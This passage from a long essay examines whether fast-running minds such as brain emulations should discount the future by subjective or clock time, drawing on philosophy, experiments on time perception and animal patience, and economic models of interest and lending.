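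Podgorski's own example supports this explanation. Jekyll needs a painful operation, and he must take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. It seems obvious that Jekyll should choose the shorter operation, even though the self who would suffer the longer one is only weakly connected to him now. If so, an em at k = 1,000 may have reason to care less about which projects it will be pursuing a calendar year from now, when it will be a thousand subjective years older, but it has no such reason to care less about whether it will be in pain.

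### The time traveller's watch

Time travel separates a person's own time from the world's, so it provides another way to test which one matters. In a 1976 paper, David Lewis distinguished external time, or time itself, from the traveller's personal time, which is roughly what their wristwatch measures. More precisely, personal time is the measure on which the traveller's life follows the usual patterns, so that food digests, hair grows and memories accumulate at the normal pace. A trip 300 years into the past might take five minutes of personal time.

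Philosophers have used such cases mainly to study future bias, the preference for having pains behind us and pleasures ahead. In one of Podgorski's examples, Deloreas can have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow, or travel back to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. The medieval operation is centuries in the past, but that is hardly a reason to choose it, since she has yet to go through it. In *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, Kristie Miller concludes from a series of time-travel scenarios that these preferences have nothing to do with the structure of time. Sorensen goes further in *Time traveler confirms five minute hypothesis!*, holding that every norm, including prudence, applies to personal time.

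These examples are about direction, but a trip into the future can test distance. Suppose a traveller is about to go 1,000 years forward in five minutes by her watch, and will have painful dental work when she arrives. If she dreads near pains more than distant ones, she would surely dread this one as if it were five minutes away. Personal time looks like the right measure of nearness both here and for the frozen mind.

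Different measures of personal time disagree for a fast mind. If someone straps a wristwatch to the computer that runs an em at k = 1,000, then after a calendar year the watch shows that one year has passed, while the em has accumulated a thousand years of memories and its virtual hair has grown for just as long. The watch and the memories agree for Lewis's traveller, so our reactions to the traveller cannot show which of them we were relying on, and we cannot infer from those reactions that a fast mind should measure nearness in subjective time. The more precise definition supports using subjective time if the em lives entirely in a virtual world, but it is unclear how it applies to an em that also depends on ageing hardware and on deliveries from outside.

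The experiments on time bias don't resolve this. *Future bias in action* (Latham and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 1,462 people, found significantly less future bias when participants considered scenarios in which they could affect their own past experiences. *The rationality of near bias toward both future and past events* found evidence against the idea that people favour nearness only in the future. Both studies concern how people treat the past and the future, not whether they would measure distance in time by the clock or by their memories.

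### How much an experience counts

A related dispute is about how long an experience lasts rather than how long it takes to arrive. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "principle of subjective rate of time", which holds that where the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. In one of their examples, an upload is sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four calendar years would mean 4,000 years of experienced imprisonment, whereas four subjective years would be over in 35 hours.

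Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that nobody has explained what subjective duration is in a way that makes it matter. The time has to feel longer or shorter. A belief about how much time has passed is not enough, since someone who has six minutes of pain and always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen considers two theories of what it is for time to feel longer or shorter.

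On one theory, time seems to slow down when we notice our thoughts running fast compared with events around us. This fits reports from people in mortal danger. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Mogensen accepts that the theory may be right about such cases, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster relative to the outside world. There may also be no common unit for comparing how much very different minds think.

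The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Some evidence suggests that vision works this way. People looking directly at a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it is hard to say how many frames such a mind would have. If it has one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

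Mogensen tries to rescue the idea that frames matter. Perhaps a mind with more frames picks up brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out, and perhaps those peaks are disproportionately bad. That would not make a perfectly steady pain any worse, though. Or perhaps we are unconscious between frames, and a faster mind fills in the gaps. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, filling the gaps multiplies the time spent in pain by at most

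1 + y/x

If frames and gaps were equally long, the pain could at most double. A millionfold speed-up could make pain a million times worse only if ordinary people were conscious for about a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because more clock time would be spent in pain.

Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive than any theory. In it, tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's brain throughout her life, and computers later replay it at various speeds. One replay takes decades and another less than an hour, but each feels the same from the inside, so they seem to contain the same amount of happiness and suffering. Mogensen replies that to call two experiences indistinguishable, we have to say which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other. The replays are very different if we match them by clock time, and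 matching them by subjective time assumes what the thought experiment was meant to prove.

Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feels it for two. Each moment of the shorter pain can be paired with an identical moment of the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse. A definition of "indistinguishable" that accepts any such pairing is therefore too loose. The example is a weaker objection to subjective time itself, because the mind does twice as much processing during the longer pain. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Mogensen finds the view that clock time is the right measure much more plausible than it first appears, but gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

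*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends subjective duration against an earlier version of Mogensen's paper. Its author imagines an arcade game that lets a player live through decades of love, work and grief in a few minutes. Few players would accept that these decades counted for only a few minutes of their life. They would feel differently about a game that merely implanted memories of those decades, even though they would wake with the same memories.

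The author accepts that subjective time is the speed of thought, but argues that Mogensen has the wrong thoughts in mind. When we imagine thinking faster during a headache, we imagine our thoughts racing while the part of us that has the headache carries on as before. If that part sped up too, the world would seem to slow down, and the author suggests that more of the *subject* would then be having the headache. In symbols, if E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time t, measuring by the clock gives a total of

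∫ E(t) dt

while the author's proposal gives

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is how fast the subject is running at that moment. For a mind at constant speed, T′(t) is simply k, so the total is k times as large.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for emulations, where whatever processing produces the pain speeds up along with everything else. Our reaction to racing thoughts in a human head may be a poor guide to that case. But the proposal assumes that the subject is a stream of thought. The author reports Mogensen's response that we could equally well be our feelings, in which case faster thinking would not obviously mean more of us. The author partly sympathises with this response, but also admits to still believing that subjective time matters partly because the intuition is so strong. They could not trade a second of agony for half a second of it that felt like a million years.

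### How much its delay counts

Even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how long an experience lasts, that does not imply that a mind should discount by subjective time. Suppose an em at k = 1,000 is due a subjective week of holiday in 30 calendar days and discounts at 3% a year, in either subjective or calendar time. The table gives the holiday's present value as an equivalent length of holiday for a human today.

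| | Delay by wall-clock time | Delay by subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Length by subjective time | nearly 7 days | about 14 hours |
| Length by wall-clock time | about 10 minutes | about 51 seconds |

The measure of length determines how the em's holiday compares with a human's, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to relieve a fast mind's pain or a slow one's. Patience depends instead on the measure of delay, which determines how the holiday compares with the same holiday today.

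If the em can choose between one subjective week off now and two subjective weeks off in 30 days, the later holiday is twice as long on either clock, so the choice doesn't depend on which clock measures its length. The em should wait if it discounts by wall-clock time and take the week now if it discounts by subjective time. It can also measure length in subjective time and agree with Sidgwick that delay doesn't matter at all, and then it should wait. Chris Heathwood, a philosopher whom Mogensen cites in the draft, similarly distinguishes length from delay. Heathwood holds that someone's welfare depends on how long they have a thing while still wanting it, but not on how long they wanted it before getting it.

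Waiting is itself an experience, so the subjective length of a delay can matter to the choice. If the em finds waiting tedious and can't sleep through it, then on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle the 82 subjective years before the longer holiday could be reason enough to take the shorter one now, even if the em has no pure time preference.

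## What perceived time does to patience in people and animals

Some evidence suggests that people discount by something other than clock time, whether or not it is rational to do so. Psychologists have measured perceived delay, which is how long a coming wait seems to someone at the moment of choosing. Perceived delay differs from subjective time. A month contains more subjective time for a fast mind, but it might not look longer to that mind in advance, and even if it did, the mind might not be less patient as a result.

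### How a steady discounter can look hyperbolic

Our senses respond more to proportional changes than to absolute ones. A second candle makes a dark room much brighter, but a hundred-and-first makes hardly any difference. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner formulated this as a law that the perceived strength of a stimulus grows as the logarithm of its physical strength. If people perceive future delays the same way, the second year of a wait adds less to its perceived length than the first.

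Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, show how this could produce a hyperbolic curve. Suppose that a delay of t clock years seems to last

c ln(1 + bt)

where b sets how soon the compression begins and c sets the overall scale. If someone discounts this perceived delay at a constant rate ρ (rho), a benefit gets the weight

e^(−ρc ln(1 + bt)) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

where a = ρc. When a = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola, with b in place of κ. So a person could discount at a perfectly steady rate by their own sense of time and still look hyperbolic to anyone holding a calendar. They would also still break plans, because a gap of one day looks large when it starts today and tiny when it starts in a month.

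If a person's perception speeds up by a factor of k, and their sense of a coming delay depends on how much they will experience during it, we replace t with kt and the weight becomes (1 + bkt)^(−a). Speeding up perception therefore multiplies b by k and leaves a unchanged. As k grows, the relative weight of two distant benefits levels off, as it does with the ordinary hyperbola, but now at (t₁/t₂)^a. In that limit, a benefit twice as far away keeps 71% of the nearer one's weight if a = 0.5, and 25% if a = 2.

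### How long a year seems

Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people to mark on a 180 mm line how long various delays seemed, from "very short" to "very long". One experiment used delays of three months, one year and three years, and another used delays from three months to three years in three-month steps. Apparent length grew more slowly than calendar length, and both logarithmic and power curves fitted the marks better than a straight line. Discount rates calculated from calendar time fell as the delay grew. When the researchers used perceived time instead, the rates stopped falling for most delays.

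People marking delays on a line with a fixed end might have to squeeze the long ones together, so Kim and Zauberman, in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, gave 66 students an on-screen bar that they could stretch as far as they liked. The students judged twelve delays of up to three years, then said how much they would want for waiting that long for a $75 gift certificate. On average, a delay of t months seemed to last 1.05 × t^0.72 months, so three years seemed about six times as long as three months, though it is twelve times as long.

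The students' average annual discount rate fell from 119% at three months to 41% at three years when measured in calendar time, but only from 75% to 53% when measured in perceived time. The drop between neighbouring delays was statistically significant in six of eleven cases using calendar time and in two of eleven using perceived time. The differences between individuals are more relevant to fast minds, because some people perceive every delay as longer than others do, and this is the closest analogue in these data to a higher mental speed. Those people discounted more steeply, but the correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

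Bradford and colleagues repeated the exercise with real money and shorter delays. Their 178 participants handed over their watches and phones and sat in a windowless basement at the London School of Economics. They marked how far away one day, one week and so on up to 52 weeks seemed, then made 108 choices between £100 soon and a larger sum later. Each participant had a one-in-twenty chance of being paid for one of these choices, with a cheque they could not cash before the due date.

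| Delay | Estimated annual rate, clock time | Estimated annual rate, perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 111% | 23% |
| 1 week | 95% | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 13% |
| 13 weeks | 77% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 63% | 12% |
| 52 weeks | 56% | 12% |

From one week onwards, the rates by perceived time are too close to tell apart statistically. People still seemed to treat today as special, which compressed time does not explain. But the correction lowers the rates by a puzzlingly large amount. Bradford and colleagues scaled each person's marks so that one calendar day counted as one perceived day, yet the one-day rate falls from 111% to 23%. And if a year seems shorter than 365 of those days, the same choices should imply a higher rate per perceived year. The levels in the last column are therefore hard to trust, which also weakens the evidence from their flatness.

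The measured compression also depends on how people report each delay. In Kim (2010), *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers’ Time-Related Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation, participants who gave each delay a number instead of drawing it as a line showed no compression. Kim attributes this to people compressing large numbers in the same way as long delays, so that the two effects cancel. That may be right, but some doubt remains about what the drawn lines measure.

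The exact shape of the compression hardly matters for people, but it matters enormously for fast minds. Kim and Zauberman summarised their students' choices with the hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.72t), with t in years, which is what steady discounting of logarithmic time would produce. We can compare it with steady discounting on the power curve, setting the rate so that the two agree at one year. (The 0.72 in the hyperbola and the 0.72 in the power curve match by coincidence.)

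| | Logarithmic time | Power-curve time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 3 months | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Weight at 1 year | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Weight at 2 years | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weight at 3 years | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Two years relative to one year, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two years relative to one year, k = 1,000 | 0.50 | about 10⁻²² |

These curves would be very difficult to tell apart in an experiment on people. But at k = 1,000, one describes a mind that would wait an extra year to double its reward, and the other describes a mind that would not wait for any reward that exists. The limit on how impatient a fast hyperbolic mind becomes therefore depends on the logarithm being exactly right over delays that nobody has tested.

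### Making a delay seem longer

If perceived delay drives discounting, changing how long a delay seems should change how patient people are. Kim tried this with sound. One group heard a pulse every 190 milliseconds while judging delays of 10 to 60 days, and another heard one every 1.5 seconds. The fast pulses made the delays seem about 25% longer. In a further experiment, 218 students listened to the Beatles' "Across the Universe" at either 98 or 55 beats a minute. With the faster version, 62 days seemed 23% longer, and the average discount rate over that delay was 427% a year instead of 317%. (The dissertation gives some of the other averages the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

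Fast pulses are the closest these experiments come to speeding up a mind. Psychologists have long used them to make people overestimate durations of a few seconds, and one theory is that the pulses speed up an internal clock. But several of Kim's results only just reached statistical significance, and none of the results show that the students were thinking faster.

Some things that make a delay seem longer have nothing to do with speed. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman (2012), in *Space, Time, and Intertemporal Preferences*, found that imagining a more distant place makes a future delay seem longer and people less patient. In another of Kim's experiments, students read either that people live to about 80 or that the brain starts to decline at 39. Three months then seemed 19% longer to the second group, who wanted $89 instead of $78 to wait that long for a $55 gift certificate. The explanation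 is less clear here, because people who think they have few good years left have an obvious reason to want things sooner, however long three months seems to them.

Comparing groups in this way can also mislead. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, asked one group to rate how long 3 hours and 50 minutes was, from "very short" to "very long", and another group to rate two and a half days. The first group gave higher ratings, presumably because each group judged its duration against a different standard. Kim's listeners may likewise have used their lines differently, although this would not explain why they also asked for more money.

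Bröder and Krauß avoid the problem by having the same person compare two delays. They wanted to know why people discount less when a researcher gives the date of a payment instead of the number of days until it. Participants had six seconds to decide, for example, whether "21 days" or "January 29" was the shorter wait. Delays seemed about 17% shorter when given as dates in the first experiment, with 140 people, and 7% shorter in the second, with 80. The second figure is probably more accurate, because the first experiment covered too narrow a range of differences. Participants' minds ran at the same speed throughout, so wording alone can change how long a delay seems.

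Mitra and Srivastava (2025), in *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices*, tested whether precarity makes people less patient by making time seem to pass more slowly. Participants ran a simulated farm, choosing between fast-growing crops and slow-growing teak, while unpredictable expenses began to reduce their income. Each round took 15 seconds, and players occasionally reported how long the last one had felt. Among the 96 players in the final analysis, those for whom rounds felt longer after a shock than in the calm period also tended to give up more teak (r = −0.24). Two other measures of the distortion gave weaker, non-significant correlations.

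On average, though, rounds after a shock felt no longer than rounds in the calm period, but people still planted less teak. Something other than time feeling longer must have caused at least part of the drop, and running short of money is an obvious candidate. The players were also judging rounds that had just ended, while their choice of crop depended on how long future rounds would seem.

Mitra and Srivastava point out that any rise in the discount rate can be redescribed as a proportional rise in the perceived delay. Doubling ρ and doubling c have the same effect on a, and only a can be measured from choices. They used this equivalence to convert the results of five earlier studies of financial shocks into time distortions. Most were between 6% and 54%, but one was 337%, which is large for a perceptual illusion. The redescription can't by itself show that perceived time is the cause. Showing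 that requires a separate measure of how long the delay seems, and the correlations with such measures have so far been modest.

### The same curve without any delay

A rival explanation is that people discount hyperbolically because delayed payments are hard to value and they make mistakes. Someone who is unsure how to value $50 in seven years may settle on a middling figure, and give a fairly similar one for $50 in two years. Their answers then change too little with the delay, so they discount too much for short delays and too little for long ones, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

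Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. They asked 500 people to value payments due after various delays, as well as payments that would arrive immediately but had been repeatedly "shrunk" by 4%. Fifty dollars shrunk twelve times is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31, and shrunk 84 times it is worth about $1.60. Nobody has to wait for the shrunk payments, so neither impatience nor a distorted sense of time should affect how people value them, and any wrong answer costs the participant money.

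People still made the hyperbolic mistake when payments shrank in steps with no delay. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. With real delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. With shrinking, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, so the pattern was 86% as strong without delay. People who made the mistake in one task also tended to make it in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

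Two further results support the same conclusion. In an experiment with 645 people, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their valuations and gave them some of the questions twice. Among answers that were both confident and consistent, discount rates fell only a tenth as much as among the rest. In another experiment, people who had to work out the payments or dates from algebraic expressions within 25 seconds discounted more hyperbolically.

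This is strong evidence against treating the hyperbola as a direct description of what people want. It is less clear how much it counts against the perceived-time models. People might compress a count of 84 steps for the same reason that they compress a delay of 84 months. Time perception would then be one example of a general weakness with large quantities, and we could learn little about time in particular from the compression. Kim's music result is harder to explain by complexity, because confusion should make people less sensitive to the length of a delay and gives no particular reason for the whole delay to seem longer.

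The two explanations have different implications for fast minds. If the hyperbola comes from compressed time, an emulation would probably inherit it at any speed. If it comes from rushed or poor mental arithmetic, an emulation with a subjective week to spend on each choice could mostly correct it, bringing its choices closer to an exponential curve. Its plans would then be more consistent, but if it discounted exponentially by experienced time, it would also lose the hyperbola's protection against extreme impatience about distant rewards.

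### Flicker and waiting in animals

Animals differ in perceptual speed far more than people do. A flashing light looks steady above a certain rate, and that rate is a rough measure of how finely an animal's vision divides up time. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy et al., 2013) compared more than thirty vertebrate species and found that small animals, and those that burn energy fast for their weight, could see faster flicker. People stop seeing a flicker at about 60 flashes a second, leatherback turtles at about 15, and golden-mantled ground squirrels at about 120.

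If animals discount by experienced time, and the fastest flicker they can see indicates how quickly they experience it, small animals with fast perception should give up waiting sooner. Stevens (2014) found that smaller primates do wait less in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, which combined experiments in which 13 species chose between a little food now and more food later. Species with larger bodies, larger brains, longer lives and larger home ranges waited longer. Neither social group size nor brain size relative to body size made a difference.

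The four traits that predicted waiting are so closely correlated that Stevens had to combine them into a single measure. Each could affect patience independently of perceptual speed. A small monkey has less fat to live on while it waits, a short-lived one has less future to provide for, and an animal with a large home range may be used to travelling a long way for food. Waiting also takes time that an animal could spend foraging elsewhere. Neither Stevens's study of patience nor Healy and colleagues' study of perceptual speed measured both.

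Diet matters even between animals of similar weight and way of life. In an experiment that Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser published in 2005, common marmosets waited about 14 seconds for six pieces of food instead of two, whereas cotton-top tamarins waited about 8. Marmosets feed by gouging holes in bark and waiting for sap to ooze out, while tamarins hunt insects, which escape if the monkey hesitates. This difference in diet seems a more natural explanation than a difference in how fast they see.

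The size of the differences is another reason for doubt. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment waited about two minutes, some fifteen times as long as the tamarins. Flicker vision varies only eightfold, from the leatherback turtle to the ground squirrel. If every animal waited for the same number of flickers, the waiting times of the turtle and the squirrel would differ by less than those of these two primates.

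The ranking of species by patience also changes from one task to another. Rosati and colleagues found in 2007 that chimpanzees were more willing than people to wait two minutes for extra food, although people often wait years for money. Flicker vision depends heavily on the retina, so an animal that sees fast may not think fast. The comparison across species is consistent with discounting by experienced time, but it would probably look much the same if perceptual speed had no effect on patience.

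### From a slow afternoon to a thousandfold speed-up

The human experiments changed perceived delays by about 7% to 25%, far less than a thousandfold. On the hyperbola that Kim and Zauberman fitted to their students' data, a benefit 30 days away keeps 94.4% of its weight. If the 30 days seem a quarter longer, it keeps 93.1%, and if they seem a thousand times longer, it keeps 1.7%. The experiments offer some support for the drop from 94.4% to 93.1%, but the 1.7% figure is an extrapolation far beyond the changes they produced.

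These studies also measured how long a delay looks before anyone has lived through it, which may have little to do with how fast time passes for the person. Kim asked 175 students to judge the length of tones lasting up to 30 seconds and of delays of up to 60 days. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.31, and some of that may come from students who drew long lines for every answer. Bradford and colleagues found that participants who underestimated how long they had been in the basement tended to see future delays as longer, which is hard to explain with a single internal clock that runs fast or slow.

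So a newly made emulation at k = 1,000 might not be impatient at first. Offered a reward in 30 days, it may picture the delay as it did when it was human, and choose accordingly. After living through one calendar day, which takes it nearly three subjective years, it would presumably start to picture a month differently. Since people's patience depends so much on whether a delay is described by its end date, how far the emulation's patience then fell might depend on whether it thought of the delay as lasting 82 years or as ending on the 14th of next month.

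In at least one model, speed alone would not lengthen experienced time. Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, measure the passage of time for an artificial agent by how much its memory changes as it learns about its surroundings. By this measure, a fast mind that learned a thousand years' worth of mathematics in a month would go through an enormous stretch of time. If it spent the month watching a cargo ship cross the Atlantic, it would learn little more than a person watching the same ship, and the month might be hardly any longer for it than for the person. In their simulations, the kind of model an agent used to predict the world also affected how it discounted the future, with some agents discounting exponentially and others hyperbolically.

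## Saving, borrowing and pausing among minds of different speeds

The fast minds in the examples so far have mostly chosen alone between a reward now and a reward later. A mind that can trade could instead borrow against the later reward, or sell its claim to someone who doesn't mind waiting. A mind that runs as software can also switch itself off until the reward arrives. So a mind could discount steeply by experienced time and still have good reason to take on slow projects.

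### Planet time and ship time

*The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which the economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1978 and published in 2010, is the best-known analysis of a market with two clocks. He described it as a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject. Less time passes on a very fast ship than on the planets it travels between. If a voyage takes n years by the planets' clocks, it takes n√(1 − v²/c²) years on board, where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. A trading voyage has to earn at least as much as the money invested in it would have earned in interest over the same time, and the amount of interest depends on which clock measures that time.

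Suppose a merchant on the planet Trantor spends C on a ship and cargo, trades on Earth, and comes home with goods worth R. If each leg takes N years by planet time and the interest rate is r, the voyage is worthwhile by planet time if

R ≥ C(1 + r)^(2N)

and by ship time if

R ≥ C(1 + r)^(2N√(1 − v²/c²))

At 80% of the speed of light, a round trip that takes 20 years by planet time takes 12 years on board. At 5% annual interest, a voyage that costs 100 credits has to bring back 265 to break even if interest accrues by planet time, but only 180 if it accrues by ship time. A cargo worth 200 credits would therefore cover the voyage only if interest accrued by ship time.

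Krugman argues that planet time is the right measure because the merchant could have used the money to buy a bond on Trantor instead. The bond would have been worth 265 credits when the ship returned, however little the merchant had aged.

The same reasoning applies to an em at k = 1,000, which experiences more time than passes on the calendar. Suppose it can put £100 into a project that pays £110 in 30 days, while bonds pay 5% per calendar year. The project is worthwhile if it pays more than £100.40, which is what the bonds would return. If the em required a 5% return for each of the 82 years it will experience, it would demand about £5,500 and turn the project down. That would be a mistake even if it cared only about this afternoon, because it could invest its £100, borrow £109.56 against the £110, and spend that today instead of £100.

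Krugman also considers a merchant who settles on Earth and never goes back to collect on a bond. The merchant can sell the bond to someone travelling the other way, so planet time still determines its value. Similarly, an em whose career lasts five calendar weeks can buy a thirty-year bond and sell it on retirement. Krugman's other theorem is that competition equalises interest rates if investors can hold assets on both planets. If ems and humans can buy each other's bonds, they should also face a single interest rate per calendar year, although it will seem tiny to the ems.

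### An impatient owner plants a forest

The economist Irving Fisher had already worked out what a shared loan market does to investment. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, imagines a landowner with three ways to use a plot. A mine yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it runs out. A farm yields $450 a year for ever. A forest yields nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and $500 a year from the fifth year on. The value of each today depends on the market rate of interest:

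| Use of the land | At 5% | At 4.5% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |
| Farm | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Mine | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |

At 5% the owner should dig the mine, even if they would prefer a steady income. They can lend out part of the early proceeds and so turn the mine into $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than the farm would have paid.

Now suppose the owner is an em running at k = 1,000, with a pure time preference of 1% per subjective year. If it has to live on what the land produces, $2,000 at the end of the first clock year is worth about nine cents to it today, and the forest is worth almost nothing. But if the market rate is 4%, it should plant the forest, because it can sell the planted land for $11,300 to a buyer who will wait for the income, and would get only $9,450 for the mine.

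Jack Hirshleifer's 1970 textbook, quoted on Econlib, calls this principle the Separation Theorem. With perfect competition and complete markets, an owner's preferences don't affect the choice of what to produce. In Fonseca's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, the owner first invests until another pound would return no more than the market rate, then borrows or lends to get the pattern of spending they want.

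The theorem fails if the owner can't borrow or sell. Fisher's example is someone whose whole fortune is in young trees they can't mortgage. That person has to starve or give up some of the land, and people called such owners "land poor". An em with a brilliant but unsellable idea would be in the same position, and might drop it for work that paid by the subjective hour.

### Where the impatience shows

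A mind that invests like everyone else can still spend very differently. Fisher describes a man who would give up $1.10 next year to have $1 now, when he can borrow $1 by repaying only $1.05. As he borrows, he has more to spend this year and less next year, and he stops when an extra dollar now is worth just $1.05 of next year's money to him.

We can work out how far a fast mind would go. Let θ (theta) be its wish to smooth spending, defined as the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when its spending rises by 1%. If θ = 1, doubling its spending halves the value of an extra pound. A mind that spends c₀ now and c_t after t wall-clock years values an extra pound at c₀^(−θ) now and c_t^(−θ) then. A pound saved grows to e^(rt), where r is now the continuous rate of interest, but the mind gives the later date a weight of only e^(−kδt). It can't improve its plan by moving money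 between the dates when

c₀^(−θ) = e^(rt) · e^(−kδt) · c_t^(−θ)

Solving for c_t/c₀ gives the growth of spending per wall-clock year:

(r − kδ)/θ

This is the Ramsey rule solved for growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the rule to connect interest rates with expected economic growth. The next table uses r = 5%, δ = 1% and θ = 1.

| Speed-up (k) | Growth of spending per wall-clock year | Growth per subjective year | Spending |
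|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | doubles in 17 years |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | stays constant |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.5% | halves in 14 years |
| 100 | −0.95 | −0.95% | halves in 9 months |
| 1,000 | −9.95 | −0.995% | halves in 25 days |

At k = 1,000, spending falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 37 days. With θ = 2, the same fall would take 73 days.

The em wouldn't feel like a spendthrift, because it experiences 37 days as 100 years, though to an outsider it is ruining itself. When θ = 1, the best plan is to spend a fraction δ of one's wealth in each subjective year. An em and a human with £1 million each would therefore both spend about £10,000 in their first subjective year, but the human would earn about £50,000 in interest over that year and the em £50. After one calendar year, the human would have £1.04 million and the em about £48. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent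 Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) contains the same formula in yearly steps, with wealth growing each year by a factor of (βR)^(1/θ), where β is the weight on next year and R is one plus the interest rate.

### Who would lend to whom

In the online cryonics discussion about which clock to use for discounting, one participant concluded that fast minds would end up in debt to slow ones. This didn't seem to be a problem, because fast minds would do more work and could afford the interest. Biological humans, too slow to compete intellectually, might live on what the ems paid them.

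The formula implies more debt than lenders would allow. Suppose an em at k = 1,000 expects to earn £100,000 per calendar year for ever, after paying for its hardware. At 5%, those wages are worth £2 million today. If it could borrow the whole amount, it would start out spending at a rate of £20 million a year. A calendar year later, interest would take nearly all of its wages, and it would be spending less than £1,000 a year. It would then have little reason to keep working. Lenders could foresee this, so they would limit how much it could borrow.

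Impatient borrowers tend to end up at their borrowing limit. *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (2025) proves that, in a standard model with fluctuating incomes, everyone is at the limit in the long run if and only if their discount rate exceeds the interest rate by at least a certain margin. A discount rate of 10 a year seems to exceed an interest rate of 0.05 by more than that margin, although an em whose work might run out next subjective week could still want a small reserve.

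Another participant doubted that minds of very different speeds would lend to each other. A slow lender couldn't keep track of which fast borrowers were reliable, and a fast borrower wouldn't wait for a slow lender to deliberate. A human who checked on a borrower at k = 1,000 once a month would be checking once every 82 years of the borrower's subjective time. The suggested solution was a chain of lenders, each dealing with minds fairly close to its own speed. If each borrower ran ten times faster than its lender, three loans would connect a human to the thousandfold em. Even if each loan added a percentage point of interest, the em would pay 8% instead of 5%, which makes almost no difference to a mind discounting at 1,000% a year. The risk of default is therefore a stronger objection than the cost of the chain.

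Hanson suggested in the 1994 article on uploads that lenders could guard against default by refusing credit to an upload if any other copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the whole family of copies at once. Hanson compared uploads seizing everyone's capital to today's children refusing to repay their student loans. Such revolts are rare between groups who live and work together but more common between groups who live apart. This is only partly reassuring, because minds that differ a thousandfold in speed can barely hold a conversation.

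Hanson also gives a reason other than impatience for fast minds to be in debt. A new copy needs a computer to run on and may have no money, so it might start with a loan for its hardware. If copying also pushed wages down towards the cost of living, the copy could take a long time to repay the loan. Finding that ems owed money to humans therefore wouldn't by itself show that ems discounted by experienced time.

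### What happens to the interest rate

These figures all assume a 5% interest rate. Hanson suggested that the rate would rise with upload speed if faster uploads increased their wealth correspondingly faster. That rise would make slower people much more tempted to save. If the rate rose a thousandfold along with k, a fast mind would face the same choice per subjective year as a human does today, and its spending would grow by 4% per subjective year.

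A rise that large seems unlikely while factories and power stations still take time to build. Hanson pictures retired humans in an em economy living on their investments. If those investments doubled every month, about as fast as the economy, the continuous interest rate would be about 8.3 a year, and a human who invested £1 would have £4,096 after a year. An em at k = 1,000 with δ = 1% would still run down its wealth, but its spending would take five months to halve instead of 25 days. If investments doubled every 25 days, the em would neither save nor borrow.

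Higher interest rates would also change which projects get done. In Fisher's example, a rise from 4% to 5% makes mining a better use of the land than forestry, whoever owns it. Separation protects a slow project from its owner's impatience, but not from a market rate raised by other people's impatience. At a rate of 8.3 a year, even a perfectly patient human would have no financial reason to plant trees.

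How long fast minds could keep the rate high depends on how long their money lasts. The NBER working paper *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* shows that a group whose members discount at different constant rates should not use a constant rate for its joint investments. Under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the group's rate should be lower for more distant dates. Suppose a human and an em at k = 1,000 share a fund of fixed resources on equal terms, each with δ = 1% per subjective year and θ = 1. They should discount almost immediate benefits at about 500% a year, benefits due in six months at about 8%, and benefits due in a year at about 1%. The em takes nearly all of its share early, so the distant benefits go to the human. A steady supply of new fast minds with their own money would keep the rate high for longer.

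### Sleeping through the wait

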